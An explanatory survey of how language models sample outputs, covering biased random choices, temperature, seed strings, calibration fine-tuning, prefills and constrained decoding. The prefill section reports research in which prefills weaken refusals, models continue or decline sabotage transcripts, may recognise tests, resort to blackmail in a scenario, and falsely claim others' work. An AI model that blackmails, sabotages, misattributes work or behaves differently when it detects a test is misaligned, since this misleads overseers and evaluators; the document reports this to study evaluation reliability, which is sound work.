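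Ansari compared 15 pairs of base and instruction-tuned models on picking random numbers, and the tuned model was further from uniform in every pair. For numbers from 1 to 30, Gemma 3 4B had a TV of 0.135 before tuning and 0.966 after. When Ansari started the tuned model's reply with "Answer: ", it gave 17 a probability that rounds to 1.000. Tuned models almost never chose multiples of 10 or the ends of the range. Base models also chose the ends less often than other numbers, but away from the ends they chose multiples of 10 about as often as other numbers.

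People have similar habits. In older studies that Ansari cites, 28% of people asked for a digit said 7. Imitation can't fully explain GPT-4o's result, though, because a model that accurately imitated people would output 7 about as often as they say it.

Jang and colleagues suggest that rewards for single answers contribute to the problem. If a reward model scores 7 even slightly higher than 3, a model earns the highest average reward by always answering 7. This fits the later stages of OLMo-2's training, but rewards can be only part of the explanation. OLMo-2's error had already risen after training on example responses. The error also rose from 0.20 to 0.45 in Mistral 7B, whose developers describe its post-training as using examples without reinforcement learning from human feedback.

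### Why temperature can't repair it

A network first computes a score called a logit for each token and then converts these scores into probabilities. If the logits of A and B differ by g, their probabilities at temperature τ have the ratio

P(A) / P(B) = exp(g / τ)

To produce A 70% of the time and B 30%, the gap g between their logits, divided by the temperature τ, must equal ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85. Jang and colleagues measured a gap of 14.75 in GPT-4o with this target, so the temperature would have to be about 17. OpenAI's API allows at most 2, and at that temperature B would still appear only about once in 1,600 calls. The gap was only 6.5 without the instruction to follow a 70/30 split, so the instruction concentrated more of the probability on one answer.

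A higher limit wouldn't solve the problem, because temperature acts on the whole vocabulary. At a temperature of 17, a token with a logit 40 below A's would be about a tenth as likely as A. If 100,000 tokens had that logit, the output would nearly always be one of them. Gu and colleagues tried temperatures up to 10 on Qwen3 models. The samples still failed the statistical tests, and many replies no longer contained a number in the requested format.

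Temperature also can't change which answer is more likely. When Arabi and colleagues described a coin that lands heads with probability 0.005, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct gave heads a probability of 0.678. A higher temperature moves this probability towards 0.5 and a lower one moves it towards 1, so no setting brings it close to 0.005.

The guarantee for prefixes still holds, but the model's distribution after the prompt doesn't match the one the prompt describes. *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) calls this "probabilistic miscalibration" and lists best-of-n selection among the methods that depend on accurate sampling. But best-of-n doesn't require the model to follow a stated distribution. It works less well when the model gives nearly the same output each time, because there is little to choose from.

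### Seeds written by the model

One of the seven prompt changes in Jang and colleagues' study asked GPT-4o to think of a random number between 0 and 1 and then convert it into an answer. For the 70/30 target, this meant answering A if the number was below 0.7. GPT-4o converted its numbers correctly, but for this target they ranged only from 0.23 to 0.65, so it answered A every time.

Misaki and Akiba's *String Seed of Thought* (2025) uses a longer source of randomness. The model writes a random-looking string and derives its answer from the string, for example by adding up the character codes and taking a remainder. Small variations anywhere in the string can change the answer. Misaki and Akiba report almost ideal results, but say that the method works best with highly capable models.

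The random strings that models write are themselves biased. *Mutual Debiasing via Dual-Seed Comparison for Probabilistic Sampling in Large Language Models* (Guo, Lv and colleagues, 2026) asked six models for random 16-character strings, and none used the characters evenly. Kimi K2.5 used only 29 of the 95 available characters. In a separate test, Qwen3.5-27B repeatedly started its strings with "K7mP9xQ2".

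Their remedy is to have the model write two strings, shuffle each one and compare them character by character. It writes a 1 where the first string's character has the higher code and a 0 otherwise. If both characters come independently from the same distribution, neither is more likely to be higher, however biased that distribution is. Ties count as 0, so the probability of a 1 is

P(1) = (1 − P(tie)) / 2

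If 4% of the comparisons are ties, this is 0.48. The model then reads the resulting bits as a number between 0 and 1 and converts it into a draw. Guo and colleagues compared this method with direct requests and single strings, using five models and five continuous distributions. It came closest to the target in 24 of the 25 combinations. The method still depends on correct arithmetic, and the independence assumption is doubtful because the model writes the second string with the first already in its prefix.

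### Random numbers from outside

A program can generate the random number and put it in the prompt, so that the model only has to convert it into a draw from the distribution. In an example from Gu and colleagues, the prompt contains the number 0.639 and a list of seven colours. The model multiplies 0.639 by 7, gets 4.48, and returns the fifth colour. With supplied numbers, Qwen3 models with at least 4 billion parameters passed the test for uniform choices, and those with at least 8 billion also passed for a normal distribution. The same models fail when asked for a draw directly, but not because they misunderstand the distribution.

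In verbalized rejection sampling, a program proposes samples and the model decides whether to accept each one. Xiao, Zenn and colleagues (2025), in *Flipping Against All Odds*, had a program flip a fair coin, then gave the model a description of the target coin and asked whether to accept the result. After each rejection, the program flipped again. If the target coin lands heads with probability 0.7, the model should always accept heads and should accept tails with probability 0.3/0.7, or about 0.43.

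The model still has to make a random decision, but its errors affect the result less. If it accepts tails 60% of the time instead of 43%, heads comes out with probability 1/1.6, or 0.625, instead of 0.7. An error of 0.17 in the acceptance rate becomes an error of 0.075 in the result. Over 101 target probabilities and four wordings, Llama 3.1 70B's average error fell from about 0.20 to 0.06. The method has limited practical use, since a program that can flip a fair coin can also draw from the target directly.

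Many models can make exact draws by writing and running code, provided the random seed changes between calls. When Gu and colleagues gave Gemini models this tool, the models wrote suitable code, but each call seems to have started a new session with the same seed, so the draws were the same every time. Telling the models to seed the generator with the current time solved this for Gemini 3 Pro. Gemini 2.5 didn't always follow the instruction, and calls made at nearly the same moment could still give related results. It is safer for the program that calls the model to make the draw.

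The model can also supply the distribution and let a program sample from it, which is called verbalized sampling. In an example from *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), the user asks for five jokes about coffee with a probability for each, and a program picks one using those probabilities. The survey experiment used essentially the same method. The program samples exactly from the stated distribution, but the probabilities are the model's estimates and may be inaccurate, and an answer missing from the list can't be drawn.

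### Training models to match a distribution

Developers can also change the model's probabilities through training. In *Probabilistic Calibration Is a Trainable Capability in Language Models*, Baldelli, Kuriakose and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned 12 models with 0.6 to 27 billion parameters on requests for a single random number from a named distribution, and compared two kinds of training target.

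The first kind turns the target distribution over whole answers into next-token probabilities. Suppose the toy model should produce *ax*, *ay*, *bx* and *by* with probabilities 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4. The first token should then be *a* with probability 0.1 + 0.2 = 0.3. After *a*, the next token should be *x* with probability 0.1/0.3, or about 0.33. After *b*, it should be *x* with probability 0.3/0.7, or about 0.43. Training moves the model's probabilities towards these values. The second kind draws many answers from the target and trains the model to predict them in the usual way.

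The two fine-tuning methods worked about equally well. On 12 types of distribution not included in training, they reduced the error by a median factor of two to four. The error is the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far probability has to move along the number line to match the target. Fine-tuning also beat seed strings on the models in the study. Even when Baldelli and colleagues chose the best temperature for each prompt after seeing the results, the original model beat both fine-tuned versions only for the smallest model.

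The training hurt arithmetic most. Scores on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, fell substantially. Baldelli and colleagues suspect that training on short answers without reasoning makes models reason less on other tasks. Overall scores on general benchmarks also fell for most of the smaller models, but rose for some larger ones, including Qwen3-14B.

Arabi and colleagues used reinforcement learning instead. A common method scores a group of outputs for the same prompt and reinforces those that score above the group's average. If every output receives the same score for how well the group matches the target, none is above average and the model learns nothing. They therefore reward each output separately:

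reward = 2 × (target probability of the answer − its share among the other outputs)

Suppose the target is 70% heads and a group of 11 outputs has ten heads and one tail. For each head, nine of the other ten outputs are heads, so its reward is 2 × (0.7 − 0.9) = −0.4. The tail's reward is 2 × (0.3 − 0) = 0.6, so training makes tails more likely. If all 11 outputs were heads, their rewards would be equal and the model would again learn nothing, so the method needs some variation in the outputs to start with.

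For the coin with a target of 0.005, this training lowered the probability that Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct gave heads from 0.678 to 0.041. The model largely kept its general abilities, whereas supervised training on the target probabilities damaged them in the same study. But on types of distribution it hadn't trained on, its median TV was still 0.38 after subtracting the expected sampling error. The best method without training removed only 19% of the error.

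### When the valid outputs can't be listed

When someone can write down the outcomes and their probabilities, a random number generator is exact and takes less compute than any of these methods. It can't replace the model for a request such as "name a random city" or "write a medical exam question", because nobody has a complete list of valid outputs to draw from. Baldelli and colleagues point out that the intended distribution may also be unstated.

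The model can write a list itself, but long lists tend to be incomplete. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) compared verbalized sampling with a plain request for all the answers in one reply. With up to 100 answers to simple questions, GPT-4o covered 87% of the valid answers with verbalized sampling and 93% with the plain request. Listing is even less practical for essays or stories, which have far more possible outputs.

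A user can still control the distribution of any feature they can list by having a program choose its values. Zhao and colleagues asked models for medical multiple-choice questions with the correct answer spread evenly over positions A to D. GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, put the correct answer at C 54.6% of the time and at A only 4.5%. A program could choose each position at random and tell the model to put the answer there, so the model would only have to follow an instruction about one question at a time. Features that nobody thought to randomise, such as which diseases the questions cover, would still follow the model's default distribution.

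Fine-tuning may help with open requests, such as naming a city or an animal. Baldelli and colleagues tried 102 of these and drew 100 answers to each. After the first kind of training, the share of distinct answers from Qwen3-14B rose from 11% to 49%, although the training had included only numbers. These requests have no known target distribution, so the result shows that the answers are more varied, but not that each appears as often as it should. More variety can also mean worse answers. Fine-tuned versions of GPT-OSS-20B produced more distinct responses on NoveltyBench, a test of varied and useful writing, but their overall score fell from 3.8 to between 2.2 and 2.6.

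## Prefixes the model did not write

Sampling after a prefix is exact no matter who wrote the prefix, because a model gives the same probabilities after identical tokens. But text from someone else usually differs from what the model would have written, and this difference affects how post-trained models continue it.

Text is on-policy for a model if the model wrote it, or plausibly could have written it at that point, and off-policy otherwise. The distinction matters most for prefills, passages that someone else places at the start of the model's turn or inside it. Safety researchers use prefills to put a model in situations it would rarely reach by itself, such as halfway through an act of sabotage, and watch what it does next. Prefills can also weaken a model's refusals of harmful requests.

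### Lower entropy on a model's own text

*From Simulation to Enaction* (G. and Lindsey, 2026) reports that post-trained models have three to four times lower next-token entropy on their own text than on other text. The size of the gap depends on the comparison. Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct had a median entropy of 0.02 nats on its own chat replies and 1.74 nats on web pages, but web pages also differ from chat replies in subject and format.

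In a fairer comparison, five models answered the same 20 questions, and each model then processed all the answers as if it had written them. Every model had its lowest average entropy on its own answers. If this were because one model wrote more predictable text, that model's answers would have had the lowest entropy for all five models. The gap between a model's own answers and the others' was 0.1 to 0.4 nats for models with about 70 billion parameters, and there was almost no gap at 2 billion.

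The base version of Llama 70B showed no such gap, but it was processing text written by the instruction-tuned version. OLMo-3 32B provides a cleaner test because G. and Lindsey tested the model from each training stage on text it had generated itself. The base model again showed almost no gap. After training on example responses, the model had lower entropy on its own text, but only when the text appeared in the assistant's turn. Training on preferences extended the effect to text in the user's turn and text with no chat formatting, and reinforcement learning on checkable answers widened the gap. Training on example responses and training on preferences both use text that the model didn't generate during that training, so a model can develop the effect without training on its own outputs.

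### A signal of surprise

The proposed mechanism involves surprise, which is −ln p for a token that had probability p. In the toy model, the surprise of *a* as the first token is 0.51 nats and that of *b* is 0.92. The average surprise over the model's own samples equals the entropy, which is 0.67 nats here. Text from other sources tends to contain more high-surprise tokens.

To see how surprise affects the next prediction, G. and Lindsey took a fixed context, added one token and measured the entropy again. They repeated this with likely and unlikely tokens. If H is the entropy before the token, S is the token's surprise and ΔH is the change in entropy, the results roughly fit a line:

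ΔH / H ≈ a × (S − H) / H + β

The slope a was similar for the instruction-tuned model in a chat, the same model on web text, and the base model on web text. In all three, an unexpectedly surprising token raised the entropy of the next prediction. The intercept β was near zero on web text and strongly negative in chats, so in a chat entropy fell even after a token that was exactly as surprising as expected. Probability theory doesn't require these patterns. In the toy model, for example, the more surprising first token, *b*, leads to the lower entropy, 0.33 nats compared with 0.69 after *a*.

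G. and Lindsey then looked for a representation of surprise inside Llama. They averaged its activations at each level of surprise and shifted the activations towards one average or another. Shifting towards high surprise raised the output entropy and shifting towards low surprise lowered it, so this representation has a causal effect on the entropy. The activations also encode the entropy of the upcoming prediction, but shifting that signal across its full range of 0.93 nats changed the output entropy in chats by only 0.04 nats. Surprise probably explains only part of the gap between a model's own text and other text, and how it changes the entropy is still unknown.

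### Reporting a prefill

Post-trained models often settle on a topic before they write the first word. When asked to think of a food and explain why it is interesting, the instruction-tuned version of Llama named far fewer different foods across 50 samples than the base version did, much as GPT-4o often chose 42. G. and Lindsey used this to compare the same words as on-policy and off-policy text. The opening "Haggis is" is on-policy after a request to describe haggis, but usually off-policy after a request to think of any food. In all eight subject areas they tried, the rest of the reply had higher entropy when such an opening followed the open request than when it followed the specific one. The effect was reversed in the base model, perhaps because many topics were still likely and the opening narrowed them down.

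Llama could also report many of these prefills when asked. To find out how, G. and Lindsey waited until the reply was finished and then replaced the network's stored values for the user's message with those from the request about haggis. In the five subject areas where short prefills reliably triggered a report, the replacement lowered the probability of the verdict "prefilled" from between 0.56 and 0.99 to below 0.01 in four areas and to 0.16 in the fifth. The model therefore seems to compare the reply with the topic it would have chosen, but only when it has to give a verdict. The part of the replacement that overlapped with the surprise and entropy signals had no effect on the verdict. A model can therefore react to a prefill in its probabilities without being able to report it.

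Low entropy isn't enough to make a model claim it wrote a text either. *The Assistant as a Privileged Persona* (G., 2026) asked Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct whether it had written various short texts. For its own one-sentence summaries, the model gave the answer "me" a probability of 0.85 to 0.88. For famous texts it had memorised, such as the Declaration of Independence, the probability was near zero, although their entropy was very low. But the model was about as confident that it had written its base model's summaries as it was about its own, so its answer seems to depend on whether it could have written the text.

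### Detecting a prefill and resisting it

A model that refuses to continue a prefilled threat may be reacting to the threat rather than to the prefill. To avoid this problem, Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, tested models on 1,527 harmless choices, such as indie games or blockbuster games. For each model, they kept only the questions it answered the same way in all seven rewordings, which left 652 for Claude Opus 4.5. They then inserted a passage in favour of the option the model had not chosen. They placed it at the start of the model's reasoning, at the start of its answer, or in the conversation as a complete earlier reply, after which the user asked for a final choice. In the main tests, the tested model had written these passages itself, after being told to argue for that option.

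Wang and colleagues measured detection by asking the model afterwards whether all of its text was its own, with only "me" or "not me" as possible answers. They counted the model as resisting if its final position moved away from the prefill, whether or not it mentioned tampering.

Opus 4.5 detected 34% of the prefills in its reasoning, 35% of those in its answers and 9% of the inserted earlier replies. It never flagged an unaltered conversation. The detection rates are low partly because the model had to answer immediately. With the most effective prompting, it detected 95% of the reasoning prefills. Some of that success came from the test's format. When Opus explained its verdicts on reasoning prefills, 97% of the explanations mentioned an unusual structure, mostly the visible reasoning tags, which it rarely writes in reply to casual questions.

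Detection and resistance often occurred separately. With inserted earlier replies, Opus returned to its usual choice without flagging anything in 28% of cases, and flagged the text but went along with it in 4%. With prefilled answers, these figures were 12% and 28%. Detection and resistance also depended on different properties of the passage. Having another model reword the passage multiplied the odds of detection by about 5 to 23 in the three Claude models, but had little consistent effect on resistance. The odds of resistance were 6.5 to 32 times higher in all eight models when the passage contained arguments against a model's usual choice instead of for it.

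Resistance therefore isn't good evidence that a model has recognised a prefill. A model with a strong preference for indie games may return to them after any opening, including one it wrote itself. Opus resisted 87% of reasoning prefills on questions about ethics and power-seeking, up from 49% on the harmless choices, but its detection of prefills fell to about chance. When it objected, it treated the prefilled position as a trick question or its own mistake.

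#### Task success and hidden formatting

In longer transcripts, models often judge authorship by cues that have little to do with who wrote the text. Wang and colleagues showed models records of coding tasks and found that Gemini models and GPT-5.2 were more likely to claim the successful ones. Gemini 2.5 Pro claimed a repair that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had made, adding "I remember the whole thinking process." Claude Opus 4.6 instead disowned nearly everything, including most of its own successful work, so its high detection rate on these transcripts is little evidence that it can tell its own work from that of other models.

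The test software was another source of error. When it reloaded saved conversations, it sometimes added tags to GPT-5.2's messages. The tags didn't appear in the researchers' viewer, but they were sent to the model, and Opus 4.5 cited them as evidence of tampering. Removing the tags changed Opus's attribution rate on chat transcripts by 24 percentage points.

To compare models on the same material, Wang and colleagues also replaced single assistant turns in 198 existing conversations and asked 14 models how suspicious individual turns were. Opus 4.6 did best, rating a replaced turn as more suspicious than an original one about 80% of the time. GPT-4o did slightly worse than chance. Because the original turns came from public datasets, this test measures whether a model notices a break in a conversation, not whether it recognises its own writing. When simply asked to continue the conversation,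 each model mentioned tampering in fewer than 1% of its replies.

#### Newer models

Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2 are the newest closed models in those tests, so the detection rates of later ones are unknown. More recent evidence exists for open models, but it concerns a different cue, the role label that chat systems attach to each message. In *Where Is the "Self" of a Large Language Model?*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) placed the same text under the assistant, user and system labels. In 13 of 25 models, the internal activations distinguished the assistant version from the other two. Seven of those 13 also attributed the assistant version to themselves when asked. Qwen3.8-27B, for example, answered "you" with probability 0.77 for text under the assistant label and at most 0.07 for the same text under the other labels.

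When Li and colleagues gave the assistant version the internal marks of a user message in six of the seven models, the rate of "you" fell to 0.07 or less. The model hadn't necessarily written any of this text, so the label alone was enough for the model to treat the text as its own. A prefill also carries the assistant label, which gives these models evidence that they wrote it, even if an unfamiliar style or opinion is evidence against that.

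### What a continuation after a prefill measures

A continuation from a prefill shows what the model does after that text, but evaluators often want to know what it does after text it would write itself. The two can differ even if the model doesn't react to who wrote the text. The toy model ends a string in *y* 34% of the time, but an evaluator who always inserts *a* would measure 50%, and one who always inserts *b* would measure 10%. To recover the natural rate, the evaluator has to weight the result for each prefix by how often the model writes that prefix: 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.34. If the model would almost never write any of the inserted prefixes, no weighting can recover the rate.

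This problem affects tests of whether a model will continue misbehaviour that is already under way. Wang and colleagues used 500 synthetic transcripts in which an AI agent does something seriously wrong, such as sabotaging research, and presented the agent's actions as the tested model's own. GPT-5.2 declined to continue about 94% of the time, compared with 58% for the much older Claude 3 Haiku. The improvement may be due to better alignment, but newer models may also be better at recognising a prefill or a test. When asked, Opus 4.5 disowned 88% of the transcripts. The researchers could not measure a false positive rate because they had no comparable transcripts of Opus misbehaving by itself.

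Suppose a model would continue its own sabotage half the time, but never continues sabotage in a transcript it recognises as someone else's. If it recognises 88% of the transcripts, the test will show it continuing the sabotage only 6% of the time (0.12 × 0.5). This is a pessimistic case, since a model that identifies a transcript as someone else's when asked may not have used that information when it generated the continuation.

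Experiments on reasoning models show that the source of a passage can change its effect. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) gave four models a scenario in which some of their responses involved blackmail, and added sentences to the models' reasoning that expressed doubt or raised ethical concerns. Handwritten sentences and sentences from other models had almost no effect on the rate of blackmail. When the researchers instead sampled many possible next sentences from the model itself and kept one with the intended meaning, the effects were much larger, and some kinds of sentence eliminated blackmail. Sentences that the same model had written in other contexts also had little effect, so the effect depends on how well a sentence fits the reasoning before it, not just on whose style it is in. The comparison isn't perfectly controlled, because the sampled sentences may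 also have differed in content.

An inserted passage can also change the length of a model's reasoning without changing its answer. *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?* (2026) reports that inserting random text often made the reasoning more than 50% longer, though models frequently still reached the right answer. Paraphrasing the reasoning shortened it by about 60% in most models.

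### Making prefill tests more reliable

The most direct remedy is to use the model's own samples, as Macar and colleagues did. An evaluator generates many continuations, keeps those that show the property of interest, and continues generating from them. Very rare behaviours, which are often the ones evaluators most want to study, take too many samples to find this way.

For those cases, a prefill can at least resemble the model's own writing. When Wang and colleagues used five of Opus 4.5's ordinary replies as examples for writing the passages, detection fell from 34% to 6%, from 35% to 0% and from 9% to 0%, while resistance fell by less. An undetected prefill may still be text the model would never have written, so this removes one source of error, but the result is still not an estimate of natural behaviour.

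Wang and colleagues recommend reporting detection and resistance separately. A detection rate is hard to interpret without a false positive rate from unaltered conversations, and a resistance rate should be compared with results from prefills that argue for the model's usual answer. Evaluators should also check the raw text sent to the model for hidden formatting. Warning a model that its text may contain prefills can affect both measures. In Opus 4.5, the warning raised detection by 24 to 28 percentage points, but it also raised the share of answers that counted as resistance from 1% to 12% in unaltered conversations with an earlier reply.

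## Conditions on the finished text

Some conditions apply to the finished text, for example that the last line rhymes, that there are exactly 200 words, or that every opening bracket has a closing one. A program can check these quickly. Sampling from the model's distribution restricted to texts that pass the check is much harder, because the condition changes the correct probabilities for every token, including those long before the rhyme or the last bracket.

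### The exact next-token rule

Suppose the finished text must meet a condition C. The exact conditional distribution divides the probability of each text that meets C by P(C) and gives every other text zero. To sample from it left to right, a program needs the probability of each next token given both the prefix and C. Bayes' rule provides it:

P(token | prefix, C) = P(token | prefix) × P(C | prefix + token) / P(C | prefix)

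The model already computes P(token | prefix). The term P(C | prefix + token) is the lookahead factor, the probability that the finished text will meet the condition if the model continues as usual. The denominator is the same for every token, so the program can multiply each token's probability by its lookahead factor and rescale the results to sum to one.

In the toy model with the condition "ends in *x*", the lookahead factor is 0.5 after *a* and 0.9 after *b*. Multiplying the first-token probabilities by these factors gives 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30 for *a* and 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36 for *b*. Dividing each product by their sum gives 0.45 for *a* and 0.55 for *b*. For the second token, *x* has a lookahead factor of 1 and *y* has 0, so *x* always follows. This reproduces the exact conditional distribution worked out earlier.

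### Blocking forbidden tokens

Most software uses a simpler rule. At each step it finds the tokens after which no valid text is possible, sets their probabilities to zero and rescales the rest. *Constrained Decoding for Diffusion Language Models via Efficient Inference over Finite Automata* (Dang and Ermon, 2026) describes this as a standard part of the systems that serve language models, used to enforce formats such as JSON. In effect, blocking tokens this way replaces the lookahead factor with 1 whenever some valid continuation exists, however unlikely, and with 0 otherwise.

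On the toy model, *x* can follow either *a* or *b*, so the program blocks nothing at the first step and starts with *a* 60% of the time. At the second step it blocks *y*, which gives *ax* a probability of 0.60 and *bx* 0.40. Every output is valid, but the frequencies are wrong, with a total variation distance of about 0.15 from the exact distribution. Blocking moves all of the 0.30 probability of *ay* to *ax*, while exact conditioning would share it between *ax* and *bx*.

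The distortion can be much larger. In *Grammar-Aligned Decoding*, Park, Wang and colleagues (2024) asked Mixtral-8x7B for a binary string ending in 1, and it complied about 90% of the time. They then enforced a grammar, a set of rules defining valid strings, that allowed only 00000 and five-digit binary strings starting with 1. The model was about equally likely to start with either digit, and the grammar allowed both, but a first 0 had to be followed by four more zeros. The share of strings ending in 1 fell to 30%. Without the grammar, the model would almost never have written 00000, so exact conditioning would almost never return it.

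Blocking a single word has a similar effect. *Guaranteed Generation from Large Language Models* (Kim, Thonet and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of "malaria". Exact conditioning would make the model less likely to start a sentence about mosquitoes raising the risk of something, because such a sentence tends to end in that word. Blocking lets the model write the sentence up to that point and then forces another ending.

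Kim and colleagues also measured the effect of forcing a word to appear. They had Gemma-2B, a small open model, write 30-token texts, and a program inserted "amazing" as the last token if it hadn't already appeared. The KL divergence of the exact distribution from this sampler was 6.06 nats. For the unmodified model, it is −ln P(C), because the exact distribution divides the probability of every valid text by P(C). Gemma-2B writes "amazing" in 0.23% of texts, which gives 6.07 nats. By this measure, forcing the word brought the output hardly any closer to the exact distribution, even though every text then met the condition. Nearly all of the texts were ordinary ones with "amazing" added at the end.

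### Why the lookahead factor is hard to compute

The lookahead factor is a sum over all possible continuations of the text. *Semantic Probabilistic Control of Language Models* (2025) gives the example of a text that has to end in the word "love". With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and a fixed last token, the sum for a 20-token text has 10⁹⁵ terms, one for each choice of the first 19 tokens.

In an n-gram model, an older type of language model, the next token depends only on the last few tokens, so a program can treat all prefixes that end in the same few tokens as one case. If checking the condition also needs only limited memory, the program can work backwards from the end of the text and compute every lookahead factor in reasonable time. This merging doesn't work in a modern language model, because the next token may depend on the whole prefix.

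Pachet and Roy prove that no other shortcut works in general, unless a widely held belief about computation is false. Their proof starts from a logical formula with m true-or-false variables and builds a model around it. The model first writes m digits, each 0 or 1 with equal probability, which assign a truth value to every variable. If this assignment makes the formula true, the model ends the text immediately. Otherwise, it writes one filler token before ending the text. Every next-token probability is quick to compute because it requires checking at most one assignment.

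Now require the text to end immediately after the m digits. The texts that meet this condition are exactly those whose digits satisfy the formula, and each has probability 1/2ᵐ. Therefore

P(C) = number of satisfying assignments / 2ᵐ

For example, the formula "(v₁ or v₂) and (not v₁ or v₃)" has three variables and eight possible assignments. Four of them satisfy it (010, 011, 101 and 111), so P(C) is 0.5. Dividing the valid texts' probabilities by P(C), the normalising constant, makes them sum to one. A program that could compute P(C) for every such model could count the solutions of any formula. This counting problem is #P-hard, meaning it is at least as hard as counting the solutions of any problem whose solutions a computer can check quickly. No known method solves it efficiently for all large formulas.

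The proof's only condition is a fixed length, so even a simple condition can make the problem hard. Fixing the number of syllables is at least as hard, because it is the same as fixing the length when every token has one syllable. Pachet and Roy also use the same construction to show that finding a model's most likely text is NP-hard, which helps explain why systems use greedy decoding and beam search instead.

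These are worst-case results. The proof uses a model built to encode a hard formula, and the theorem doesn't establish how hard the computation is for an ordinary model and condition. It also applies only to computing the constant exactly. An estimate is often easy to get. For example, if 300 of 1,000 sampled texts meet the condition, P(C) is about 0.3.

Pachet and Roy suggest that their results explain why models often miss a requested metre by one syllable, but the connection is loose. In the word-count tests described earlier, compliance depended heavily on the wording of the request, although the required computation was the same each time, so the failures in those tests depend at least partly on what the models have learned about instructions.

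### Rejection sampling

Rejection sampling produces exact samples and does not require the constant P(C). It draws complete texts from the model until one satisfies the condition, then returns that text. Each draw produces a particular valid text with probability P(text) and satisfies the condition with probability P(C), so the method returns that text with probability P(text) / P(C), which is its probability under the exact conditional distribution.

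Rejection sampling needs 1/P(C) draws on average, which is about 1.5 for the toy model and 435 for Gemma-2B and "amazing". Unlike the computation needed to continue a prefix, this number grows without limit as valid texts become rarer. For a formula with 100 variables and one solution, it would be about 10³⁰. No exact sampler could be fast for every formula unless P = NP, because it would have to output a satisfying assignment, and finding one is NP-hard.

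### What next-token models can't represent

Another option is to train a second model whose ordinary output follows the conditional distribution. This is easy for the toy model, where the new model starts with *a* 45% of the time and always writes *x* second. In general, though, a suitable model may not exist.

In *Limitations of Autoregressive Models and Their Alternatives*, Lin, Jaech and colleagues (2021) consider texts that consist of a formula followed by an assignment that satisfies it. Scoring such a text is easy, because a program only has to check the assignment, but predicting the next token after the formula can be very hard. Suppose we add a new first variable to a formula, so that the new formula is true exactly when this variable is 0 or the original formula is true. Any assignment that starts with 0 satisfies the new formula, but one that starts with 1 does so only if the rest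 of it satisfies the original. The probability that the next token is 1 is therefore above zero only if the original formula has a solution, and deciding whether it has one is NP-complete.

Under a standard assumption in complexity theory, a model that handled all such texts would need a size or running time that grows faster than any polynomial in their length. More training data wouldn't help, because the theorem covers every setting of the model's parameters. Lin and colleagues show that models within polynomial limits can't even approximate the probabilities to within a constant factor. These results concern growth as texts get longer, so they set no particular limit for a model of a given size on short texts.

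Prime numbers are a simpler example. A program can easily write a number followed by its two prime factors if it picks the primes first and multiplies them. A model that writes left to right has to produce the number first and then factor it. *Provable Long-Range Benefits of Next-Token Prediction* (2025) shows that if factoring is hard, the output of any efficient next-token model is at a total variation distance of at least 0.99 from the right distribution once the numbers are long enough.

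A model can get around this limit by writing hidden text first. For example, it could write down two primes, multiply them and then write the visible answer. Lin and colleagues prove that hidden text of this kind makes autoregressive models considerably more powerful. Current reasoning models, which write out their working before they answer, have the same structure. But the probability of a visible text then becomes a sum over all the hidden texts that could have led to it, and this sum may be too large to compute.

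Kim and colleagues prove a related result for conditioning. Their starting model generates a formula followed by any assignment to its variables, and their condition requires that the assignment satisfy the formula. Both the model and the check are efficient. If an efficient autoregressive model had the resulting conditional distribution, it would give a formula positive probability only when the formula has a solution, so feeding a formula to the model as a prefix would test whether it has one. Therefore, if P ≠ NP, no efficient autoregressive model has this distribution. The theorem shows this for some models and conditions, not all.

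Ordinary fine-tuning has a further limitation, because it never lowers a token's probability to exactly zero. Training alone therefore can't guarantee that a model will avoid a forbidden word. Kim and colleagues combine training with rejection sampling in a method called GUARD. They train a second model, q, to approximate the exact distribution g, then draw from q until a text passes. If q′ is the distribution of the texts that pass, then

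KL(g from q) = KL(g from q′) − ln(acceptance rate of q)

Both terms on the right are at least zero, so bringing q closer to g limits both the remaining error and the number of draws. On the "amazing" task, the acceptance rate rose from 0.0023 to 0.416, which reduced the draws per accepted text from 435 to about 2.4. The remaining divergence was 0.63 nats. On another task, where stories from a version of GPT-2 needed a happy last sentence after a sad opening, the acceptance rate rose from 0.005 to 0.306.

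Prompting Gemma-2B to include "amazing" also raised its acceptance rate, without any training. But the accepted texts were more alike than exact samples, and the word was usually near the start. The average similarity between pairs of texts was 0.49 for prompting and 0.37 for both GUARD and the exact samples. Rejecting the texts that lacked the word couldn't correct this, because rejection doesn't change the relative frequencies of the valid texts.

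### Learning from earlier samples

Blocking and exact conditioning differ only in the lookahead factor, and each sample gives some information about it. Park and colleagues' method, ASAp, uses this information. It starts by estimating the factor as 1 for every prefix that the grammar allows, so it draws the first sample the same way blocking does. It then works backward through the sample. At each position, it sets the estimate for every forbidden next token to 0, then replaces the prefix's estimate with the average of the estimates after every possible next token, weighted by the model's probabilities. It uses the new estimates to draw the next sample.

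Suppose the first sample from the toy model is *ax*. The program has now found that *y* is forbidden after *a*, so it lowers its estimate for *a* from 1 to 0.5. The estimate for *b* is still 1. The second sample starts with *a* with probability 0.30 / (0.30 + 0.40), or 0.43, which is closer to the exact 0.45 than the original 0.60 was. Once a sample has started with *b*, the estimate for *b* falls to 0.9 and all later samples are exact. In the example with binary strings, a single sample of 00000 lowers the estimate for a leading 0 from 1 to less than one in a billion.

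The estimates never fall below the true lookahead factors, and Park and colleagues prove that the estimates converge to these factors. But early samples are biased, and the user cannot tell when the bias has become small enough. Parys, Vaidya and colleagues (2026) report in *Constrained Adaptive Rejection Sampling* that convergence can take thousands of samples.

The paper's own method, CARS, removes the bias by combining the same kind of record with rejection. The program keeps a tree of prefixes known to be invalid and samples from the model's distribution with those prefixes removed. If the sample is invalid, the program discards it. Either way, it adds to the tree every forbidden next token at each position in the sample, so one sample can rule out many thousands of prefixes.

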